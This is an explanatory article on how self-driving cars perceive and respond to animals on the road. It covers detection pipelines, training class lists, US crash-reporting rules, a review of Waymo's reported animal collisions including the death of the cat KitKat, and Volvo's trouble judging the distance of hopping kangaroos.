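# Animals on the road and the safety validation of self-driving cars

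## What does a self-driving car have to do when an animal is in the road?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate based on readings from cameras and other sensors. Developers produce much of this software by machine learning, training it on many labelled road recordings until it can recognise cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other things usually found on a street. Motorists often hit animals, but most kinds of animal rarely or never appear in the recordings. Manufacturers and regulators therefore have to decide how the car should respond to an animal that its training left out, and what evidence would justify letting it drive where such animals live.

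### Who is doing the driving

People use "self-driving" for two kinds of system, which differ in whether a human must watch the road. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, without a human watching the road. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a human must supervise and stays responsible.

The official definitions are based on the term "dynamic driving task". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, describes this as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, excluding strategic decisions such as where to go. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a notice from the US road safety regulator, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform the whole task on a sustained basis. Engineers also grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. NHTSA's *Third Amended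 Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, uses the same scale. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and the human must stay engaged throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are ADS. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request, but at Level 4 no one has to be, as long as the vehicle stays within its limits.

According to a one-page chart from SAE (2022), the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, you are driving whenever driver support is switched on, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes crash avoidance part of what an automated driving system (ADS) does, while a car at any level may have emergency braking as an extra. Press coverage often blurs the distinction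 between driver support and an ADS. Popular Science's *Why are 'driverless' cars still hitting things?* uses "driverless" for both a Tesla on driver assistance that struck a deer and a Waymo that killed a dog. In the Tesla, the person at the wheel was responsible for noticing the deer and braking.

The developer of an ADS defines its operational design domain (ODD): the places, hours, speeds and weather in which the system may drive. The ODD largely determines which animals a vehicle meets and how fast it is going at the time. A robotaxi that keeps to city streets at 45 km/h will meet dogs, cats and pigeons, while the same vehicle on rural highways after dark will meet deer or cattle at twice the speed. A developer can exclude snow from the ODD because it can be forecast. Encounters with animals can't be forecast, so excluding them would mean excluding every road animals might reach, which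 is nearly all of them. Outsiders cannot always find out whether a car was outside its ODD before a crash, because the reporting order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep that information confidential.

### One deer, at night

An ADS may be driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on an unlit country road inside its ODD when a deer steps out of the hedge. Before the brakes come on, the software has to sense, detect, classify and track the deer, predict its movement and plan a response. The car travels 2.5 metres for every tenth of a second this takes.

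Cameras record whatever light arrives, whereas radar and lidar (a laser scanner) send out signals and measure the reflections. According to Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, headlights help a camera mostly with reflective things such as signs and lane paint, and much less with debris or a pedestrian in dark clothes. They presumably help much less with a deer's coat too. Lidar works equally well without daylight. Waymo (2021) gave a range of 300 metres in all lighting for an older generation of its hardware, a distance the car covers in twelve seconds at this speed. Radar measures speed and direction even in fog, and Waymo's own example of its use is detecting a deer dashing out of a bush. Tesla relies on cameras alone.

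A thick enough hedge hides an animal from all of the car's sensors. Waymo says its cars handle hidden hazards by slowing down where the sensors cannot reach, as on a blind curve. That works for curves, but hedges can line a road for miles, and a car that slowed to a crawl beside all of them would itself be a hazard.

Detection means deciding whether a cluster of laser points or a patch of pixels is an object. The software typically gives each candidate a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. A high threshold may discard a deer along with the noise, while a low one causes false alarms that make the car brake for shadows and plastic bags. Developers have often chosen to reduce false alarms. *Semantic-Drive* (2025), a paper on finding rare events in driving recordings, notes that traditional systems often filter out static non-road objects as background for this reason. The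 same filter could remove an animal standing still on the verge.

A classifier names objects from a fixed list. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) write that a detector is likely either to miss an object outside the list, such as a dead animal on the road, or to confidently report it as something it does know. Some systems can also detect an object without identifying it. Nelson Law's *It’s a Zoo Out There* (2022), a law firm's blog post and a weak source on engineering, quotes Elon Musk conceding that a Tesla could register "something is there" without identifying horses. The same post relays a 2020 report of a Tesla on driver assistance that steered round a deer after apparently classifying it as a pedestrian, so a car can misidentify an animal and still avoid it. The dashboard display is not a reliable guide to what the software has registered. *Animal Interaction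 with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025) analyses online videos, including one of a Tesla going round a dead animal that never appeared on its display.

Tracking joins detections from successive moments into a single object with a position and a velocity. If a deer passes behind a signpost, the tracker may drop it and start again with no history of its movement. Trackers also commonly wait for several consistent detections before accepting an object, to reduce false alarms. At 90 km/h, a car travels 7.5 metres during a 0.3-second wait.

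Prediction estimates where the deer will be over the next few seconds. Other cars are fairly easy to predict because they mostly follow lanes, but a deer may freeze, double back, or be followed by others. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) tested a model that anticipates collisions from video clips and found that animals were the hardest of ten groups of rare events. The paper attributes the difficulty to subtle movement cues spread over the whole clip. The new model raised the early-warning score for animals from 66.1% to 78.9% and cut the false-alarm rate from 7.4% to 3.7%, while two smaller versions scored 73.4% and 67.0% on early warning. These models give warnings and are not the predictor inside an ADS, but both kinds of system have to interpret an animal's movement before the animal commits to a path.

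Planning turns the forecast into what Waymo lists as a trajectory, speed, lane and steering angle. Even when the car perceives the deer perfectly, it can still choose a dangerous manoeuvre, such as braking hard with a lorry close behind or swerving into the oncoming lane. When planning happens late, an earlier stage is usually at fault, because each stage uses up part of the same few dozen metres.

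Some newer systems don't have these separate stages. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) describe the rise of end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns sensor readings into driving decisions. The network still has to do the same work, but an engineer who wants to know why the car hit the deer has fewer intermediate outputs to inspect.

### Class lists and the long tail

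The fixed set of labels a detector can assign is called its class list, or training ontology. For example, the class list of nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, has 23 labels, according to the documentation of py123d, a software library that reads such collections. Ten are for vehicles and seven are for people, with separate labels for police officers and construction workers. All animals, from hedgehogs to moose, share the single label ANIMAL.

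A detector does not necessarily have a class for every label in its data. For the nuScenes detection contest, the organisers merged or dropped some of the 23 labels, and the mapping in *nuScenes* (Caesar, 2020) assigns strollers and wheelchairs to "void". Other datasets started with even fewer classes. KITTI, an early and influential one, has eight.

Embacher and colleagues went back over eleven such collections, 423,798 images in all, and had people label 90 rare categories by hand. Their list divides animals much more finely. It has cat, cow, deer, dog, donkey, horse, sheep and wildlife, a catch-all for other real animals, and separate classes for statues of animals, which a car can safely ignore. Under the instructions to annotators, a dummy dog that looks real counts as a dog, but a dog printed on a poster does not.

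Embacher and colleagues call a class rare if it seldom appears in driving data, even if it is common in daily life, as pets are. The 30 rarest of their 90 classes each appear in fewer than 250 of 344,966 images, or less than one image in about 1,400. A detector trained on a few examples of a rare class can at least output that class, though poorly, but it has no specific output for an animal missing from its list of classes. Many cases fall in between, such as a kangaroo covered only by a general animal label that the detector learned from dogs and cows. Researchers call an object unlike the training data out-of-distribution, and with animals this is often a matter of degree.

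Driving has many such cases. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a paper on rare failures of perception, describes a long tail, in which a few events are very common and many others are each rare. Together, the rare events occur regularly. If a thousand kinds of rare event each occur once per million kilometres, a fleet will encounter one of them every thousand kilometres on average.

Collecting more examples is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. Accidents and near-misses are dangerous and hard to stage, according to *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), so developers search the recordings they already have. Embacher and colleagues measured how well automatic image search does this, using average precision, a score that reaches 100% when every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one. The best method they tried without extra training averaged 14.27% over all classes. It scored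 40.90% for deer but only 0.14% for cats, so a developer may well have many pictures of cats in the road and be unable to find them. Object size probably explains part of the gap, since another method they tested scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third.

### What validation means

Much of this research aims to train a better detector. Researchers set aside part of their recordings, adjust the model, and report how much its score improves on that part. They call one such portion the "validation split", a confusing name because it has nothing to do with approving a vehicle. Safety validation means gathering evidence that the complete vehicle, driving within its ODD, is acceptably safe, and presenting that evidence so that someone other than the developer can check it. The resulting written argument is called a safety case.

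A model that finds 95% of the deer in a set of test images is a better detector than one that finds 90%, but whoever approves the car still needs to know which deer are in the missed 5%. Misses in single frames scattered through long sequences won't affect how the car drives, because the tracker will fill the gaps. But if the model misses all the deer on dark roads beyond 60 metres, the car may be unfit for rural highways at night. The score also doesn't measure how often the new model would make the car brake unnecessarily for objects such as letterboxes, or how often the car will encounter a deer.

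A test set taken from the same recordings as the training set has the same gaps. If the recording cars never passed a moose, a system's failure to detect moose won't lower its score. Existing law offers limited help. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes US federal vehicle standards as designed primarily around human-driven vehicles, and a human driver can recognise that a moose is in the way without a list of object classes.

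### Why animals make a useful test

Many hazards in the long tail are too scattered to study as a group. For example, nobody counts the sofas that fall off lorries. Animals get into the road often enough to appear in crash reports, insurance claims and dashcam footage, but they are too varied to list completely, so even the most careful list has a catch-all class. They also ignore signals and lane markings, so traffic rules don't help a car predict their movements.

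Crashes get reported, but near-misses mostly do not. NHTSA publishes company reports on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, where it cautions that the counts are not adjusted for miles driven. Companies do not have to say how far their vehicles went. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of encounters, meaning occasions on which an animal was close enough to the vehicle's path to call for a response. Counting those takes judgement. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of rare driving scenes, includes animals beside the road only where they may affect the vehicle. Its general scoring scale separates conditions that are noteworthy but irrelevant to the driving from those that call for a change in behaviour. A deer grazing behind a fence would presumably be in the first group until it jumped the fence.

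A collision with an animal does not by itself show that detection failed. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) needs about 57 metres to stop, assuming half a second of processing followed by braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If a deer leaves the hedge 30 metres ahead and the software detects it immediately, the car still hits it at roughly 70 km/h. At 54 km/h, the same car would have stopped in under 24 metres. Any fault in that crash lies in the speed the planner chose before the deer was visible. If the deer had been standing in plain view at 150 metres, a collision would point to a failure somewhere in the system, though the software might still have detected the deer correctly and then filtered out the detection or planned its response too late.

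Popular Science reports that Waymo called its collision with the dog "unavoidable". An outsider could test such a claim only with the sensor log, which would show when the animal first came into view, when the software first detected it, and when the brakes came on.

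## Which animals have self-driving cars hit, and what went wrong?

Most of what the public knows about driverless cars hitting animals comes from the short written accounts of crashes that fall under the Standing General Order (SGO), the US reporting rule. Companies seldom release sensor logs. Nearly all the best-documented cases involve Waymo, which is unsurprising because it drives much more than its rivals.

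### What companies have to report

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets. The release on its page covers 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026, and earlier reports are in an archive. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi fleets, republishes reports on separate pages under their NHTSA numbers, including some that companies filed after May. Its index, *SGO Crash Reports*, listed 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers, but it leaves out vehicles that don't match the site's fleet lists.

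A company must report a crash if its ADS was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, involved a vulnerable road user (such as a pedestrian or cyclist), left a vehicle needing a tow, or caused a certain amount of property damage. For driver assistance, towing and property damage don't trigger a report. Tesla therefore doesn't have to tell NHTSA about a crash in which a car on driver assistance kills a deer and suffers only a smashed headlight. The public learned from the press about the Tesla on driver assistance that hit a deer in October 2024. NHTSA notes that even when such a crash does qualify, the manufacturer may not hear of it unless the owner gets in touch.

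Until June 2025, the order required companies to report ADS crashes involving almost any physical contact, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Since then, companies have had to report minor crashes only if they cause a minimum amount of property damage, so a fall in animal reports after that date might only reflect the narrower rule.

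The reporting rules also treat pets and wild animals differently, because pets count as property. When a Waymo killed a dog in 2023, the California crash form listed the dog under property damage. Waymo reports injured dogs and cats under the part of the order that covers less severe crashes, whereas it reported a raccoon and a deer in 2026 because the car needed towing. A squirrel or a pigeon belongs to nobody and rarely damages a car, so killing one probably goes unreported, which skews the reports towards pets.

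Counting by species is even harder. The form has a single entry, "Animal", for both cats and deer, just as nuScenes has a single label. The species appears only in the narrative, if at all, and the narrative is one of three fields that a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Even the "Animal" entry can be missing at first. Waymo had to correct it for a dog that one of its cars hit at 12 mph in San Francisco in August 2024, according to the amended text in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8632*. An animal can also contribute to a crash without being hit, as when a car slowed for a dog in Phoenix and another vehicle hit the car from behind.

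Duplicate reports inflate the count. Waymo reported the 2023 dog collision in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-5762*, and Transdev, the contractor that handles Waymo's test drivers, reported the same collision in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30531-5770*. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records of highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents.

### Hidden until late

Parked vehicles figure in at least five of Waymo's animal collisions. Two happened in Austin in September 2025, on narrow streets with vehicles parked along both sides. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11698* (2025), Waymo describes a car travelling at 16 mph (26 km/h) at 2.45 in the morning when a "domestic animal" (Waymo does not say what kind) came out from in front of a parked vehicle and the front right tyre hit it. In *Report 30270-11840* (2025), the car was travelling at 26 mph (42 km/h) shortly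 before midnight when an animal that Waymo thinks was a cat came from behind a parked vehicle.

In Phoenix that May, according to *Report 30270-10957* (2025), a Waymo had just passed two parked vehicles at 20 mph and was moving back into its lane when an animal came out from in front of the second one and hit the side of the car. *Report 30270-15403* (2026) gives the fullest account of an evasive manoeuvre, from San Francisco in June 2026. A Waymo was travelling at 16 mph at 11.18 pm when a dog came out between two parked cars. The Waymo began to slow and steer left, but the dog kept going and hit its front right side. The dog's leash ended up under the tyre, so a person may have been close behind, though Waymo doesn't mention anyone.

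None of these reports gives the distance at which the animal came into view, and at these speeds a few metres determine whether the car stops in time. If an animal steps out 10 metres ahead, and the car responds and brakes as in the earlier deer example, it stops from 16 mph with almost 3 metres to spare. From 26 mph, it is still doing about 20 mph when it reaches the animal. At 26 mph on a street lined with hiding places, the second Austin car could have hit the cat even with perfect perception.

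Waymo's account of the dog killed in 2023 supports this reading. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (Guzman, 2023) quotes the company's initial finding that the software correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact". The car was doing about 23 mph in San Francisco with a test driver in the seat, who reported not seeing the dog as it ran out from behind a parked vehicle. Based on Waymo's finding, neither a missing class nor a misclassification explains the collision.

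Waymo then rebuilt the crash in simulation and replaced its software with NIEON, a model of a human driver who is always attentive and never tired. Waymo concluded that the collision was unavoidable. This is useful evidence, but Waymo built the model, ran the test and held the data. If the simulated driver started from the car's real speed and position, the test also could not show whether a driver who had slowed earlier would have avoided the dog.

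Some animals appear late without a parked vehicle being involved. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15002* (2026), a domestic animal ran off the kerb in Los Angeles at 1.15 pm as a Waymo crossed an intersection at 28 mph. The car slowed, but its front right side hit the animal. Waymo mentions nothing blocking the view, though the animal may have been standing among people or street furniture until it ran.

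### Struck at speed

In January 2026, at 3.02 am, a Waymo with a test driver in the seat was travelling at 49 mph (79 km/h) on a highway in Del Valle, outside Austin, when a raccoon ran in from the left. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13663* (2026), the car slowed to yield but hit the raccoon with its front left side. Four months later, at 1.03 am, a Waymo with a passenger and no driver was travelling at 48 mph (77 km/h) in Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo writes in *Report 30270-15249* (2026) that a deer ran into the lane from the right and the car's front right side struck it. No airbag deployed and nobody reported an injury, although the passenger was not wearing a seat belt.

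Waymo writes that the car slowed for the raccoon but doesn't mention slowing for the deer. That omission is only weak evidence that the car didn't slow for the deer, since companies choose what to put in a narrative and the form has no field for when the brakes came on. The speed on the form is the speed before impact, so the car listed at 49 mph could have slowed to 45 or 15 by the time it reached the raccoon.

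On the same assumptions as before, a car needs about 45 metres to stop from these speeds. Whether the car could have stopped in time for the deer therefore depends on whether the deer was visible on the verge before it ran, and only Waymo has the recordings that would show this.

The car that hit the deer and the car that hit the raccoon both needed towing. That is unsurprising for the deer, but a raccoon weighs perhaps 5 to 10 kilograms, and most people who hit one drive on. Teoh and colleagues note that self-driving cars have expensive, exposed sensors, so even a very minor impact can leave them unable to operate. The raccoon crash is probably in the federal data because it broke a sensor.

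### The cat under the car

KitKat was a tabby who lived at Randa's Market, a liquor store in San Francisco's Mission District, and regularly visited the bars nearby. A Waymo killed him outside the store at about 11.40 pm on 27 October 2025.

Waymo confirmed the death three days later. The company told Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, that its car had stopped for passengers and "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two witnesses told the site the next morning that they had seen KitKat sitting in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked underneath it.

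The report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in November is much closer to the witnesses' version. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), while the passengers were boarding, the cat came off the pavement and sat in the road, partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched near the front, stepped partly into the road and seemed to reach for the cat. The cat moved further under the car, and the pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement. The Waymo then drove off, and its right rear tyre hit the cat. The form lists the car's speed as 5 mph.

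In December the store's owner, Mike Zeidan, released footage from a security camera above the door. According to Mission Local, KitKat spent about 25 seconds under the car, near the front right tyre. The pedestrian was Meg Brigman, who had met KitKat in a bar twenty minutes earlier. In *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), she told The New York Times that as the car began to move, she wondered whether to hit one of its cameras or scream, but froze.

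Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, told the newspaper that the company had watched the car's own footage shortly after the death, and her description of it agreed with the store's video. She said the first statement left out Brigman, the pedestrian, because Waymo didn't want to suggest that she was to blame. That reason doesn't explain the word "darted", which at most describes the cat's last retreat from her hand, after he had been at the car for some time. Waymo did not answer Mission Local's request to see the onboard video. Without the shop's camera, the only correction to the statement would have been a numbered entry in a federal spreadsheet with the street name removed.

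Barna also confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath. Waymo designs them to have no blind spots around the vehicle, but the sensors don't cover the road beneath it, which a human driver can't see either. Better recognition of cats would therefore not have helped KitKat once he was fully under the car. The car could have detected him only earlier, while part of him was still in front of it.

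Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local that these cars "don't have a memory" and lack object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists after it goes out of sight. That is too broad, because tracking software does keep track of objects that briefly disappear from view. She may still be right about this case, since a tracker could easily lose an object that vanishes beneath the car. Waymo has not said whether its software ever detected the cat, and the detailed report to NHTSA doesn't show that it did, since an employee could have written the report from the footage afterwards.

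Brigman's actions were another sign that something was wrong, but according to Barna, the car pulled away once the pedestrian was out of its path. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymos are good at predicting how a passer-by will move, but that this one probably could not infer that a person crouching and looking underneath might mean trouble. The car treated her as an obstacle and avoided hitting her. Brigman thinks a human driver would have stopped to ask what was wrong, which seems likely. She had no practical way to communicate with the car, because bystanders are expected to scan a code on its exterior and open a page of contact details.

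Zeidan has suggested sensors under the car to detect living things, and Brigman would add a way for people outside to communicate with the vehicle. Software could also keep a stopped car from moving when something has gone under it and not come out, without having to identify the object. This would work only if the car had detected the object and kept it in memory.

### Cases with too little to go on

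At the end of November 2025, another Waymo hit a dog in San Francisco. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) says only that the front right side of the car, which had been travelling at 20 mph, made contact with a domestic animal in its lane, not where the dog came from or whether the car slowed. Waymo wrote that the animal "sustained injuries", but Barna told The New York Times that it had died, so anyone counting deaths from the narratives would miss this one. A passenger quoted in Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* was not sure that a human driver would have avoided the dog.

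A crash from October 2024 is more interesting for detection because the animal wasn't moving. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9177*, a Waymo travelling at 31 mph (50 km/h) in San Francisco at 10.12 am hit a small dog lying in the road. A vehicle ahead had apparently struck it already. The public description fits two very different failures. That vehicle may have been directly in front of the Waymo and hidden the dog until the last moment. Or the road may have been clear, in which case the software either missed a stationary object in daylight or dismissed it as unimportant.

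Other companies' cars have hit animals too. A car operated by Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, killed a duck in Austin in 2026. A property-damage rule is likely to miss collisions with animals like ducks.

### Are Waymos "pet destroyers"?

In October 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla runs a rival robotaxi service, called Waymos "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update designed to detect animals in difficult conditions at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*). According to a Daily Mail article, *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), Musk allowed that Waymo might have made some improvements, but said that "they do run over a lot of pets". A year earlier, after KitKat's death, he had defended the technology in general, posting that "Many pets will be saved by autonomy".

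Waymos have run over pets. According to Newswav, the San Francisco Chronicle reviewed NHTSA's data in late 2025 and found at least 14 collisions between Waymos and animals since mid-2021, five of them fatal. At least four more followed in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to at least 18, or 17 if the Chronicle counted the 2023 dog twice. Here are twelve of Waymo's collisions, with the speed before impact and the local time.

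| Month | Place | Animal | Speed (mph) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | San Francisco | Dog | 23 | 10.56 am |
| August 2024 | San Francisco | Dog | 12 | 10.36 pm |
| October 2024 | San Francisco | Dog, already struck | 31 | 10.12 am |
| May 2025 | Phoenix | Domestic animal | 20 | 9.14 am |
| September 2025 | Austin | Domestic animal | 16 | 2.45 am |
| September 2025 | Austin | Probably a cat | 26 | 11.34 pm |
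| October 2025 | San Francisco | Cat (KitKat) | 5 | 11.40 pm |
| November 2025 | San Francisco | Dog | 20 | 8.17 pm |
| January 2026 | Del Valle | Raccoon | 49 | 3.02 am |
| May 2026 | Burlingame | Deer | 48 | 1.03 am |
| May 2026 | Los Angeles | Domestic animal | 28 | 1.15 pm |
| June 2026 | San Francisco | Dog | 16 | 11.18 pm |

Ten of the twelve animals were pets, as expected given city driving and a rule about property. Eight of the collisions happened between 8 pm and shortly after 3 am. That might mean that the cars are worse at detecting animals in the dark, that more animals are about, or just that robotaxis are busy at those hours. Separating these explanations would require data on mileage by hour.

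Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Two of the 18 known collisions, those with the raccoon and the 2023 dog, don't count toward a driverless rate because both cars had a test driver aboard. That leaves at most 16, or about one for every 17 million driverless miles.

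A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would take roughly 1,300 years to cover that distance, and many people hit an animal at some point in their lives. This comparison favors Waymo, but it isn't a fair one, because the count includes only collisions that reached the federal data and that somebody then noticed there, and because people hit many of their animals on rural roads, where Waymo hardly drives. Still, the figure doesn't suggest that Waymos are unusually dangerous to animals.

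Waymo's safety statistics don't settle the question, since they mostly concern harm to people. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also says that in 41% of its reported crashes, no vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mph, and that such crashes usually cause only dents and scratches. A vehicle's change in velocity is a poor measure of harm to pets. If a 2,200-kilogram car hits a 10-kilogram dog at 23 mph, the car's speed changes by about 0.1 mph, whether or not the dog survives. In release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) put three crashes with small animals in the under-1-mph group, including the August 2024 crash with the dog.

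Tesla's driverless service drove 558,000 miles in its best week so far, compared with a weekly average of 3.9 million for Waymo in the second quarter of 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Even at that pace, Tesla would need about 30 weeks to drive 17 million miles. If its cars were as likely as Waymo's to have a reported collision with an animal, months could easily go by without one, and a clean record over that time would be little evidence of whose software is better.

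Tesla also has a much larger fleet of privately owned cars on driver assistance, but those miles can't substitute for driverless ones. A human is watching the road in those cars and may brake for a dog before the software does, and the reporting threshold is so high that most pet deaths would never appear in the data. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that they can't be used to compare manufacturers' safety. A fair test of Musk's claim would need both driverless fleets to report every contact with an animal above an agreed size, whether or not it caused damage, with unredacted narratives. It would also need mileage by city, road type and hour, because a fleet that stays off the road late at night will encounter fewer cats.

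The comparison with human drivers is weaker still. According to The New York Times, human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco. That figure can't be compared directly with Waymo's total, because people drive far more miles there and no one files a federal report when a human driver hits a cat. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers in the United States failed to report over half of all crashes to the police in 2019. The share must be higher for collisions with small animals, which some drivers don't even notice. To account for underreporting, Teoh and colleagues tried to count only the automated crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that count, driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, but the method will exclude most collisions that kill cats, because people wouldn't report them.

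Researchers would do better with data from cars that record their human drivers continuously, as in some naturalistic driving studies. They could then count the animals that people hit and narrowly missed on the same streets and at the same hours as the robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues note that such data are hard to get and often cover only one place and period.

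## Why do detectors miss or misjudge animals?

In October 2015 Volvo sent safety engineers to the countryside around Canberra to film kangaroos. The company had already studied moose, reindeer and cows in Sweden for a system that recognises large animals and brakes for them, and it wanted to add an animal that Australian drivers hit far more often. In 2017 Volvo's Australian technical manager said the system was misjudging the distance of kangaroos in mid-hop, and basic geometry explains most of the reported error.

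### Volvo's kangaroos

Volvo's system was driver assistance, though many headlines called the cars self-driving. Martin Magnusson, Volvo's senior safety engineer, said in Autocar Professional's *Volvo Cars begins first ever Australian tests for kangaroo safety research* (2015) that it "is not designed to take responsibility away from drivers". The car would warn an inattentive driver and then brake hard.

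Before the Australian tests began, Volvo staff had different expectations of how hard kangaroos would be to detect. In GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013), another Volvo manager, Hakan Abrahamsson, said the system would "of course" detect them once engineers had calibrated it to their appearance. Magnusson, an engineer, called kangaroos one of the hardest challenges in the project, according to CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*. He pointed out that pedestrians at least "keep on the surface", whereas the image processing has to allow for anything that jumps.

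David Pickett, the technical manager, told Australia's ABC News that when a kangaroo is "in the air it actually looks like it's further away", and when it lands "it looks closer". By then Volvo had studied kangaroos at the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve for 18 months without finding a reliable way to detect them, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Pickett's second complaint got less attention. In The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future*, he says that a kangaroo's shape is quite different when it is sitting, standing and moving. The system therefore had trouble recognising the animal as well as judging its distance.

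### How a hop becomes a wrong distance

A single camera records the direction of each point it sees but not the distance. Software can work out the distance if it assumes that the object stands on flat ground. Suppose the camera sits at height H above the road and looks straight ahead. The spot where an animal at distance d touches the road then appears below the horizon in the image by

y = f × H / d

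where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. The nearer the animal, the lower its feet are in the picture. The software measures y and turns the formula round to get d = f × H / y.

If the animal's feet are at height h above the road, they are only H − h below the camera, and they appear higher in the picture, at y = f × (H − h) / d. Software that still assumes they are on the ground puts this y into the same formula and gets

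apparent distance = d × H / (H − h)

If the camera is 1.4 metres up, behind the windscreen, and the kangaroo is half a metre off the ground in mid-hop (both figures are assumptions), the software overestimates the distance by a factor of 1.4/0.9, or about 1.56. It would place a kangaroo 40 metres away at 62 metres. The car in the earlier deer example needed about 57 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, so a system relying on this estimate would calculate that the car could stop in time when it could not.

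The animal's apparent movement is also wrong. An animal takes about 0.32 seconds to rise half a metre and the same time to come down, and a car at 25 metres per second covers 8 metres each time. The readings below are for a kangaroo that takes off 40 metres ahead and hops either straight up or straight across the road.

| Moment | True distance | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 40 m | 40 m |
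| Top of the hop | 32 m | 50 m |
| Landing | 24 m | 24 m |

As the kangaroo rises in a hop, it seems to move 10 metres away, although the car is getting closer to it. As it comes down, it seems to approach at about 290 km/h. Software that estimates speed from successive distances would calculate nonsensical speeds both times, and a tracker might discard the readings as noise.

Volvo's tests in Sweden would not have revealed this. Gilboy (2017) points out in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* that moose stay roughly level with the ground as they move. The assumption that an animal's feet are on the ground therefore holds well enough for them.

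The formula doesn't fit every account. According to FleetOwner's *Kangaroos, road chaos challenge driverless technology* (2017), the system places a landing kangaroo closer than it really is, but the formula gives the right distance on landing. FleetOwner may have misread Pickett, who perhaps meant only that the animal looks closer than it did in the air. Or the tracker may have kept using the false approach speed after the landing, which would place the kangaroo too close.

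The radar's role is harder to explain, because a radar would have given the right distance. Autocar Professional describes a radar in the grille working in parallel with the windscreen camera, and The Truth About Cars says the system measures distance by radar while also using the ground as a reference point. The camera's estimate may have overridden the radar's, or the software may have failed to match a radar echo at 40 metres with a camera object at 62 metres and treated them as two doubtful detections. Public knowledge of the fault comes from press interviews with one manager, and Volvo does not appear to have published a technical account that would show what happened.

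### Evidence from other single-camera systems

Neural networks can learn the same assumption without being programmed to make it. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) examined MonoDepth, a network trained on the KITTI street recordings to estimate distance. They pasted cars into street scenes and varied each car's size and position in the image separately. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the estimated distance still increased and was slightly too high. When they shrank the car but left its wheels in the same place, the estimate didn't change. The network had learned to judge distance from where the car touched the ground and to ignore its size.

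Camera tilt also affects distance estimates. From a height of 1.4 metres, the feet of an animal 40 metres away are only two degrees below the horizon. If braking tips the car's nose down by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the animal appears to be 53 metres away, even with all its feet on the road. MonoDepth corrected for only about 60 to 70% of such tilts.

That was one network trained on one dataset, and it wasn't Volvo's. But five years later, *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) still described ground contact as a dominant cue in driving. Its network also estimates distance from the object's size in the image and combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one it calculates to be less uncertain. An estimate from size doesn't depend on where the feet are, so it could in principle correct for a hop. But it requires the animal's real size. A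 system that expects kangaroos to be 1.5 metres tall will place a 75-centimetre one at twice its true distance. *Open Vocabulary Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2024), a paper on a single-camera detector meant to handle unfamiliar objects, reports a failure in which the detector got a bear's size and pose wrong.

Some single-camera methods make the ground assumption even stricter. The detector in *Scalable Vision-Based 3D Object Detection and Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) discards candidate objects far from the ground plane, assuming that everything of interest is near it. Such a filter might keep a kangaroo half a metre off the ground but discard a large bird taking off from the road.

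### Sensors that measure distance

Radar, lidar and stereo cameras avoid the hopping error because none of them needs to know where the animal's feet are.

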